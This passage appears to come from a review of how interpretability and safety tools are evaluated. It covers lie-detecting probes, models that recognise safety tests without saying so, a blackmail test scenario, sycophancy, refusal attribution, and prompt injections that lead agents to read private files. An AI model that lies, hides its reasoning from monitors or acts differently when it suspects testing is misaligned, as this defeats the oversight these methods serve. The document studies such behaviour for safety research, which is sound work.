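Auditors of real models also don't know whether there is anything to find. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark never penalises an agent for reporting one in a model that has none. Steering made some models admit to faults they didn't have, which suggests that false alarms would be common with some tools. The benchmark could measure the rate of false alarms by adding models that weren't trained to hide anything and counting how often agents report a serious fault in them.

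Researchers sometimes find the cause of an unplanted behaviour later. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural-language autoencoder to the problem. Its explanations referred to the language of the answer long before the model began to write in it, as if the user were a native speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, then searched the data and found such examples.

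This is better evidence than a planted behaviour can give, because nobody had arranged for the explanation to be right. But it is a single case that the researchers chose to present. To turn such cases into a test, a developer could write down every hypothesis the tool suggests, then search the data and count how many are confirmed.

Some properties can't be verified by any search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without mentioning it. They had the autoencoder explain 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any explanation referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its replies.

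The researchers had no ground truth, so they changed things that ought to affect the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same on all 11 evaluations tested, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measurement in the expected direction. These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but not the percentages themselves. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly. The randomly chosen tokens usually missed the short passage where the model did so, and even the explanations of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

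## Lie-detecting probes and labelled statements

Researchers have trained probes on labelled statements to detect lies from a model's activations. People can check whether a statement is false, so these labels have a ground truth that labels for whether a model suspects a test would lack. But a false statement can be an honest mistake. To lie, a model must believe the opposite of what it asserts, and annotators cannot see what a model believes.

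*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counted an output as a lie if it was false and the model demonstrably "knew" the truth. Its detector ran a classifier on the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a suspected lie, without using activations. Much of the later work uses probes, which take very little compute to run.

### Training and scoring a probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely used recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe it and tried to replicate it at the UK's AI Security Institute. The training data are simple factual statements, each cut off five words before its end. Each statement follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive. The probe learns a direction $w$ that separates the activations under the two instructions, using the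 last five tokens of the text at one layer. A new response with $n$ tokens then gets the score

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot h_t ,$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$.

Researchers need a threshold to decide which of the probe's scores count as lies. They usually run the model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of the responses. Recall is the share of lies that score above the threshold. AUROC needs no threshold because it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer.

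The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the honest answers in a dataset score between 1 and 2, the lies between 3 and 4, and the threshold set from ordinary instructions is 5. AUROC is a perfect 1, but recall is 0. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96 percent with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper describes a threshold based on each response's average score, but the code pooled the token scores from all the responses and took their 99th percentile. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a role-playing dataset from 96 to 73.2 percent. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original one flagged more than 1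 percent of ordinary responses.

### Instructions to lie

The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie, but each label then records the instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which probes used activations from inserted responses that stated no answer, so none was more of a lie than another. The probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A high AUROC on instructed lies is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lying.

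von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other properties that probes might detect instead. In one dataset, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will rank these the wrong way round. In another dataset, earlier examples make the false answer likelier than the true one, and in a third the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. All eight published probes failed at least one of the three tests.

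Many prompts ask for a lie indirectly, by giving the model a part to play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this produces real deception. In their example from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The model may be saying false things without lying, as an actor does on stage.

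von Klinski and colleagues count false statements in role-play as lies anyway, because users read the same false content either way. They define lying relative to the model's default belief, the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them written in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One of the researchers checked them by hand. Many of the eight probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. But a probe that follows the character's beliefs is a failure only under this definition, and the human check could confirm what the models said but not what they believed.

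### Evidence that a model knows better

A model's default belief is easy to measure. Researchers ask a question without any pressure, keep the question if the model answers correctly, and then add a reason to lie. This method assumes that the added text doesn't change the belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake, not a lie.

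Another approach is to fine-tune a model to make errors under a known trigger. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets. The models answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so the model accepts 78 instead of 68 as the answer to 23 + 45.

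The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. A probe could therefore learn to predict either one, and the prompts with Bob show which it learned. In the middle layers, probes mostly followed the correct answer. The researchers measured success by

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}} ,$$

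where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on Alice's. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap. When the researchers trained it on easy questions with Alice and tested it on hard ones with Bob, it recovered 75 percent. The floor and ceiling there average 0.53 and 0.87, so its AUROC was about 0.79.

This is good evidence that a probe can find the truth when the output is false, but Bob's errors may not be lies. Smith and colleagues compare a similar model, trained to answer wrongly when the user has a certain name, to an opossum playing dead. The model may be carrying out a learned response without trying to mislead anyone.

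### Models trained to hold a belief and deny it

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before answering. One kind believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that these models held the belief and had not just memorised the denial, the team set tasks that depend on the belief indirectly. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. Across these tasks, models of this kind and those trained to believe the user is male acted on the gender they were trained to believe 60 percent of the time when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent when based on Qwen 3.6.

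They kept only responses in which the written reasoning stated the belief. On these, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 when the same base models lied because of a prompt. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the selection favoured it because every lie was visible in the reasoning. Any test of this kind also excludes lies that nobody can detect, because researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can label it.

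Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results in this setting with more training data and a larger probe, a small Transformer that combines activations from several layers and tokens. They trained it on 163,016 transcripts in which the false statement usually contradicts something earlier in the text. Such falsehoods can be labelled from the transcript alone. Using Claude Fable 5's verdicts as the reference, they estimated that only 0.74 percent of the labels were wrong about the text. This estimate doesn't measure whether the labels match any model's beliefs.

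Their most convincing test uses two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, a reader can't tell from the transcripts which one it is. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and at a fixed threshold it flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials. It could have responded to some other difference between the two models, but another comparison makes that less likely. In that comparison, probes distinguished transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

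### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) combines several of these approaches. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes the benchmark and tests probes on it. The benchmark has 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, generated by Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. The lies include instructed ones, denials of insider trading, wrong answers to hazardous questions, and the output of models fine-tuned to lie. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance.

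In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, after other prompts have shown that it does. A language model acting as judge was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect these lies, because the text does not reveal what the tested model knows. The benchmark's own probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies, because they all scored below the threshold.

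Even 0.936 is weak evidence of lie detection here. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without using activations, has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{125}{139} + \frac{1865}{2000}\right) \approx 0.916 .$$

Random directions also do surprisingly well. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same answers with 1,000 of them, and the best 2.5 percent had an AUROC of at least 0.926.

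To remove the effect of wording, the researchers used only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest, and the middle-layer probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. The researchers also built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies. They put the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The table compares the knowledge direction's AUROC with the level that only 2.5 percent of random directions exceed.

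| Model | Random directions | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.733 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.755 | 0.840 |
| Qwen | 0.584 | 0.602 |
| Gemma | 0.622 | 0.585 |

The results for Llama and Mistral suggest that activations contain some information about whether a denial is true. The margin is small for Qwen, and Gemma's test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials also follow different questions, so a direction could partly reflect the subject or difficulty of the question.

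Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful too. Cooney and colleagues examined Llama's multiple-choice answers to hazardous questions, where a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie if the model otherwise answers correctly. When they had a model without the usual refusals check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34 percent of responses labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. They suspect about a third of the original questions have faulty answers in the key.

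A faulty answer key does not necessarily make the label wrong. If Llama believes the marked answer and gives another under pressure, it is lying even if the second answer is true. But a model that agrees with a wrong key may be guessing, and a guess can easily change with the prompt. The higher rate of disputed answers among the supposed lies fits this explanation. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects the published results.

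Asking the model about its own behaviour would not settle which labels are correct either. Llama-3.3-70B, without any special training, falsely reported four hidden behaviours in answer to 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5 percent.

### Harmful requests and harmful responses

A safety probe can also accurately predict something other than what it was meant to predict. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined probes meant to predict whether a model will behave unsafely. They labelled each example by whether the request is harmful, based on its source dataset, and separately by whether the model's response is unsafe, as judged by other language models. The probes were trained on harmful and harmless requests. The table gives average AUROCs for four models in a scenario that varies whether a request looks like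 part of a test.

| Method | Harmful request | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Three judge models combined | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Best single judge model | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The probes recognise harmful requests almost perfectly but predict unsafe responses slightly less well than a judge that reads the response. A model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and it declines. A probe trained to detect harmful requests correctly gives this example a high score, 0.998, and one trained to detect unsafe responses correctly gives it a low score, 0.069.

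A little arithmetic shows how good a probe can look without predicting behaviour at all. In a later test of the same Llama model, 500 of 1,000 requests were harmful and 49 responses were unsafe. Suppose that all 49 followed harmful requests, and that a probe gives every harmful request a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0. Its AUROC for unsafe responses is

$$\frac{500 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 451}{951} \approx 0.76 ,$$

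because it ranks each unsafe response above the 500 harmless cases and ties with the 451 harmful requests that the model handled safely. Among harmful requests its AUROC is 0.5, and 451 of its 500 alarms are false.

Li and colleagues also found that the choice of baseline could make a probe look much better than it was. The probes beat a list of 16 phrases typical of refusals by an average of 0.39, but the list did worse than chance. In another scenario, which changed the character the model played, response length predicted the label for Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe.

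In the original tests, the prompts designed to look like tests contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues fixed both flaws in the later test and trained new probes directly on the judged responses, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

| Model | Unsafe responses out of 1,000 | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
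|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

Every request in the last column is harmful, so recognising harmful requests cannot explain the results there. The activations must therefore contain other information that helps to predict the response. That information might be the model's inclination to refuse, or just the subject of the request, if the model refuses some subjects more reliably than others. A classifier that uses only the text of the request would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

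The labels for the responses still come from language models. A response counts as unsafe if at least three of four judge models label it unsafe, but the judges can make the same mistakes. In a sycophancy scenario, average agreement between three judges was only 0.44 by Cohen's kappa. The researchers had planned to compare the judges with human annotators, but they could not recover the completed annotation sheets, so they withdrew the figures for human agreement.

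### Decodable and used information

A successful probe shows that information about a property can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. In one of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so the model does not need the correct answer to produce Bob's. In the addition dataset, the model may well compute the true sum before raising its first digit. The probe that performed best on average recovered 86 percent of the gap on the sentences and 81 percent on the sums, so its performance cannot be used to tell which model needed the correct answer.

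To test use, a researcher has to change the information and leave everything else alone. Let $v$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, $h$ the activation when the model falsely denies knowing an answer, and $h'$ the activation when it honestly says that it knows one. The researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\, v .$$

If $h \cdot v$ is 2 and $h' \cdot v$ is −1, the new activation has a component of −1 along $v$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the model uses this information to decide whether to deny knowing the answer, it should become more likely to admit that it knows. Changes of the same size along random directions should have less effect, and the model's performance on unrelated tasks should stay about the same.

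If changing a probe's direction has no effect on the model's output, the model may still use the information, because it can be stored along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process with new probes. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. A thorough test would have to change all of these directions together.

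Al Zami and colleagues tested whether adding a direction to Llama's activations changed how often it disclosed an unfavourable fact in 27 role-play scenarios that gave it a reason to hide the fact. The direction of their standard probe, which ranked lies well, had no clear effect. It lowered the disclosure rate by 9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 4. A direction computed from deceptive and honest characters lowered the rate from 48 to 20 percent. The researchers suspect that it worked partly by making the model speak like those characters. The scenarios were few, and a single AI assistant labelled the answers.

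Li and colleagues tested whether three intervention methods agree on which prompts are most affected. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods, and all four models failed. Attribution patching's correlations with the other two methods were between −0.20 and 0.05. In a separate check on two of the four models, interventions changed the refusal rate by 71 percentage points in Llama and 46 in Gemma. A model can therefore fail the agreement test even when an intervention greatly changes its behaviour.

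A probe can be useful as a monitor even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. Smith and colleagues point out that the activity a probe detects could be a by-product of lying and still reveal lies. However, a new kind of lie might lack the by-product, and a test on familiar lies would not show this. A claim about causes, such as that a model refused a request because it recognised the harm, requires evidence that the model uses the information.

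## Designing human-annotated tests for refusal, sycophancy and prompt injection

Some safety-relevant behaviours, unlike a model's beliefs, have causes that people can point to in the input. When a model refuses a request, agrees with a user's mistake, obeys an instruction hidden in a web page or follows a hint, particular words in the input are probably the cause. Researchers can mark those words, change them and check whether the behaviour goes away.

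| Behaviour | What people can mark | Who decides where the mark goes | Check that the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Words that make the request objectionable | Annotators | Rewrite the words and ask again |
| Sycophancy | The opinion stated in the prompt | The researcher who wrote it | Remove or reverse the opinion |
| Prompt injection | The inserted instruction | The researcher who inserted it | Remove the instruction |
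| Use of a planted hint | The hint | The researcher who inserted it | Compare answers with and without it |

Only identifying refusals depends on annotators' judgement in these tests. Tests built from real conversations would need annotators for the other behaviours too, since users often hint at an opinion without stating it.

Annotators can't mark a model's intent, or its awareness of being tested, in the text of a prompt. They can mark the parts that look like a test, but not whether the model noticed them. Labels for intent, including labels for lying, are limited because two models could give the same harmful answer to the same prompt, one by mistake and the other on purpose, and the marks on the prompt would be identical.

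### Refusals

Most refusal datasets label the response but not its cause. For *XSTest* (2023), researchers sorted models' responses to safe but alarming-looking prompts by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes responses to 11,000 prompts, including 3,516 refusals, that a language model and human reviewers rated. Such labels help researchers collect refusals to explain, but researchers can't use them to check whether the explanations are correct.

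*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) labels the key words in each prompt that may cause a refusal, which it calls "Focus" words. In "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?", the obvious candidate is "strangle". Language models drafted the 580 prompts, 340 of them safe, and people filtered and corrected them. The researchers compared the Focus words with the words that three methods highlighted for Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.76 and deleting words 0.71.

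These scores are hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as always choosing the most violent word. The sample may also be small, because Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 91.6 percent of the safe prompts, leaving about 29 that it did not. If the comparison used only those, the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is about two prompts.

The Focus words are also guesses about what would make a model refuse. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model rephrase the prompts to avoid the words SHAP had picked, compliance on safe prompts rose to 98.7 percent. This is some indirect evidence that SHAP found words that mattered, but rephrasing can change other words too.

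A model can refuse because of a word that has nothing to do with the request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took prompts that eight models had previously answered and added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. An annotator who was asked what makes the request objectionable would have no reason to mark that word. On safe prompts that the models had refused, replacing one carefully chosen word with a harmless synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Since the synonyms kept the meaning the same, the models were evidently reacting partly to the words themselves.

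### Sycophancy

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) built prompts from separate blocks, so they knew the position of every part. One block describes an invented expert, another contains a multiple-choice question, and a third gives the expert's wrong answer. They tested five models with six arrangements of the blocks, using 285 questions with three wrong claims each.

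They applied Integrated Gradients to the model's chosen answer and added up the positive scores in each block. Their authority share is

$$\text{ASI} = \frac{P_{\text{authority}}}{P_{\text{authority}} + P_{\text{question}}},$$

where $P_{\text{authority}}$ covers the expert's description and claim. If the authority text gets a total of 3 and the question gets 1, the share is 0.75. The average share was higher when the model gave the expert's wrong answer than when it gave the right one in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. In four of the five models, the claim also took a larger part of the authority's share, relative to the expert's credentials, when the model gave the wrong answer.

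This is a comparison of averages, so it does not measure how often Integrated Gradients explains an answer correctly. Measuring that would require knowing which answers the claim had changed. Nguyen and colleagues counted every answer that matched the wrong claim as sycophantic, including any that the model would have given anyway. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the model must abandon a correct answer to match a false opinion. It also notes that no earlier work had established whether the mechanism depends on the opinion and the answer sharing words. In Nguyen and colleagues' prompts, the claim contains the letter of the answer, so a high score for the claim might partly reflect copying.

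They also computed a direction from the effect of the five highest-scoring tokens in each sycophantic prompt and used it to steer the models. In the best case, agreement with the wrong claim fell from 96 to 25 percent. However, a model that ignored the whole prompt and always answered A would also agree about 25 percent of the time. It would be wrong on three quarters of the questions, and for each of those, A would match one of the three wrong claims, giving $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{4}$. The best results for four of the five models are between 24.3 and 25.3 percent. Steering may therefore have stopped these models from using the question as well as the claim, in which case the drop is poor evidence that the attribution was right.

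### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a product review. This is probably the clearest of the four cases, because the instruction has an exact position and the attacker often requests something the model would never do otherwise.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) inserted five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer into each document. The documents averaged about 11,000 words. They cut each document into 100-word passages and had each method pick the five passages most responsible for the model's output. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one question-answering dataset.

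| Method | Share of picked passages that contain the instruction |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 |
| Remove each passage in turn | 0.17 |
| Average attention | 0.77 |
| Give the model each passage alone | 0.94 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 |

A random choice would score about 0.05, so the gradient method is barely better than chance. Removing passages one at a time does badly because four copies of the instruction remain after each removal. The same redundancy makes deletion tests fail on "Those dogs bark". The copies also split the attention weight between them, so AttnTrace measures attention on 30 random subsets of the passages, which contain fewer copies, and averages only the five highest weights in each passage.

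There is good evidence that the model uses the marked text. In a version with three copies of the instruction, the model gave the attacker's answer 77 percent of the time, and it never gave that answer when the instruction was absent. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace picked lowered the rate to 1 percent. So among examples where the model gives the attacker's answer, the share on which it uses the gold cue, $u$, must be close to 1.

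A method can also find the injected instruction without explaining the model. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three attribution methods with a detector that looks for injected text and needs no access to the model under attack. It measured overlap with the injected text by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Across seven attacks, the attribution methods scored 0.21 to 0.78 and the detector scored 0.94 to 0.98. The detector is useful for cleaning up after an attack, but like GIZA++ in word alignment, it would mark the same words whatever the model had done with them. Jia and colleagues note that attribution is less informative when the model does not carry out the injected task. In those cases, an attribution with low overlap may describe the model accurately.

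Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, avoid this problem by measuring overlap only on successful attacks. They trained a detector on the attention weights of AI agents to find the instruction behind a tool call, such as a request to read a private file. The average overlap (intersection over union) was 0.743. Because the detector learned from marked instructions, it may partly recognise how such instructions typically appear in attention. A useful check would use one injected instruction that an agent obeys in some runs and ignores in others. The text is the same in every run, so a method that always highlights it is detecting the instruction's presence rather than its effect on the agent.

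### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), they put a biased hint in a question and checked whether the model mentioned the hint when its answer changed. Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, extended the test to other hints and to reasoning models. Because the explanation being tested is the reasoning itself, a language model usually scores it by judging whether it acknowledges the hint.

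The choice of questions determines how certain it is that a hint caused the model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) added a one-sentence hint saying that a Stanford professor favours an answer chosen at random from those the model had not given, and scored only the cases in which the model switched to that answer. *CRoS* (2026) used wrong hints on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. It also used open-ended questions, because a model is less likely to guess the hinted answer without a list of options.

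Some switches would happen without the hint. Suppose a model changes its answer on 12 percent of four-option questions when the researcher adds an irrelevant sentence, and the changes are spread evenly over the other three options. The model would then switch to the hinted answer on about 4 percent of questions by chance. If it switches to that answer on 40 percent of questions when the hint is present, roughly one switch in ten is not due to the hint, and $u$ is about 0.9.

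A model may mention the hint in its private thinking but not in the answer that users read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the two separately in open-weight models. In 447 of the 452 cases where a hint about an automated grader influenced GPT-OSS-120B, the model discussed the hint in its thinking but left it out of its answer. A test that covers only the answer would therefore give a very different result from one that covers both.

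*Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model's reasoning at different points to find where a hint changes the distribution of answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) trained probes on the activations of models whose answers had changed from wrong to right because of a hint. It left the hint out of the text given to the probes so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the extra sentence. These examples could also test saliency methods. A method would pass if it gave the hint its highest score when the answer had switched and a lower score when the model had kept its own answer.

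### A worked design for refusals

This design is an illustration, and its results are invented. Three annotators read requests that a model reliably refuses and mark the words that make each request objectionable, without seeing any explanation of the model. A word is "sure" if all three annotators mark it and "possible" if at least one does, terms borrowed from word alignment. In "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", all three would probably mark "poison", and one might add "dog".

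Some requests, such as "Write to my grandmother as her bank and ask for her PIN", have no sure word because each word is harmless by itself. A word-based test cannot cover these requests, so the researchers report how many there are and continue until they have 300 requests with at least one sure word.

A saliency method explains a number rather than a whole response, so a refusal test also needs a number that represents refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log-probability that the response begins with "I can't", as about 88 percent of the refusals in its data did. The saliency method scores a hit if its highest-scoring word is labeled "sure". A second, more lenient score also accepts words labeled "possible".

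Suppose the method hits on 225 of the 300 requests, or 75 percent. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{300}} = 0.025,$$

and the 95 percent interval is $0.75 \pm 1.96 \times 0.025$, or about 70 to 80 percent. A baseline that always picks the rarest word in the request hits on 204, or 68 percent, with an interval of about 63 to 73 percent. If the two sets of hits were independent, the 7-point difference would have an interval from just below 0 to 14 points, so the method would not have clearly beaten the baseline.

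Both were tested on the same requests, however, so a paired test is more appropriate. McNemar's test ignores requests on which both hit or both miss. If only the method hits on $b$ requests and only the baseline hits on $c$, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. The difference $b-c$ is 21 in any case, but the result depends on how often the two disagree.

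| Requests where only the method hits | Requests where only the baseline hits | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 12 | 9.8 |
| 71 | 50 | 3.6 |

A 7-point lead shows that the method is clearly better if there are 45 disagreements, but it could be luck if there are 121. Published accuracies alone therefore cannot settle such a comparison.

The researchers test whether the model uses the marked words by replacing them. They might change "poison" to "photograph" and give the model each version ten times, since its answers vary. As a control, they also change an unmarked word, such as "neighbour's" to "cousin's", which should make little difference. If changing the sure words removes the refusal for 210 requests, then $u$ is about 0.7, and by the earlier bound, the 75 percent score could misstate the method's accuracy by up to 30 points.

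The researchers therefore report a separate score for the 210 requests. If the method hits on 168 of them, its score is 80 percent, with an interval of about 75 to 85 percent. Hits on these requests are much better evidence of faithfulness, because changing the marked words changed the outcome. On the other 90 requests, a hit shows only that the method agrees with the annotators, since the model may have refused because of other words, or the remaining words may have been enough by themselves.

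Changing "poison" to "photograph" in a harmful request changes both the word and what the user wants, so the test does not show which one the model reacted to. Safe requests that the model wrongly refuses can help separate the two, because replacing the word with a synonym leaves the request's meaning intact, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If the refusal then disappears, the model was probably reacting to the word.

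### Controls

A method may hit the marked words for reasons unrelated to anything the model learned. Running it on a network with random parameters measures how often this happens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018) for the finding that saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights. A random network does not refuse anything, but a researcher can still use the method to explain the probability it gives to "I can't". If the method hits on 60 percent of requests on the random network, its 75 percent on the real model is much less impressive. The random network could produce that many hits if, for example, rare words tend to consist of several tokens and so accumulate higher scores.

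One random network is not enough for comparison, because its score could be unusually low. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the smallest possible p-value with $B$ random networks is $1/(B+1)$. If the real model scores higher than each of 20 random networks, the p-value is $1/21$, or just under 0.05.

A narrower control is to shuffle the labels before training a probe, which shows how well the probe can do by fitting noise. Testing a partly trained version of the model shows which results were already there before a given stage of training. For refusals, the version from just before refusal training would be especially useful. It already represents "poison" as an important word, so a method that highlights the word equally before and after that training may not be detecting anything about refusal. A direction in the activations can be compared with random directions.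 In Zhang and colleagues' test, each model's own direction predicted the effect of an inserted word better than at least 997 of 1,000 random ones.

Simple text-only baselines are just as necessary. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy with classifiers based on the words in the model's reasoning. The probes were 15.2 points better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text baselines were 8.7 points better on Falcon-H1R. Without the baselines, the probes could have seemed to reveal something hidden in both models.

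Researchers should also fix the readout before scoring. Suppose they try 20 readouts that all have a true hit rate of 68 percent, with independent errors. The standard error is 2.7 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 73 percent on average, about 1.9 standard errors above its true rate. Choosing the readout on the test set would therefore account for most of the 7-point lead in the worked example. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer, the step and any noise settings on one set of requests and score the method once on new ones. The new requests should be unpublished, because developers may have trained a model on public prompts to stop it refusing them.

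### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Another standard, which needs no human annotation, is whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) proposed a competition based on this standard. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. In one problem about a triangle, the organisers replaced the side lengths with variables and wrote a program that computes the answer, so they can generate as many variants as they need. The ground truth is the model's performance on those variants.

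The organisers tested two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right 69 percent. The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other black-box statistics, so a winning entry need not explain the model. As in *Pando*, an interpretability method would have to beat a black-box baseline.

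The planned test set has 30 private problems and at least eight models, for about 240 cases. At 70 percent accuracy, 240 independent cases would give a margin of about 6 points either way. But a problem that misleads one model may mislead others. If the models always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 30 independent cases and the margin would be about 16 points. The organisers plan to use paired tests such as McNemar's, which will help compare entries but will not remove this dependence.

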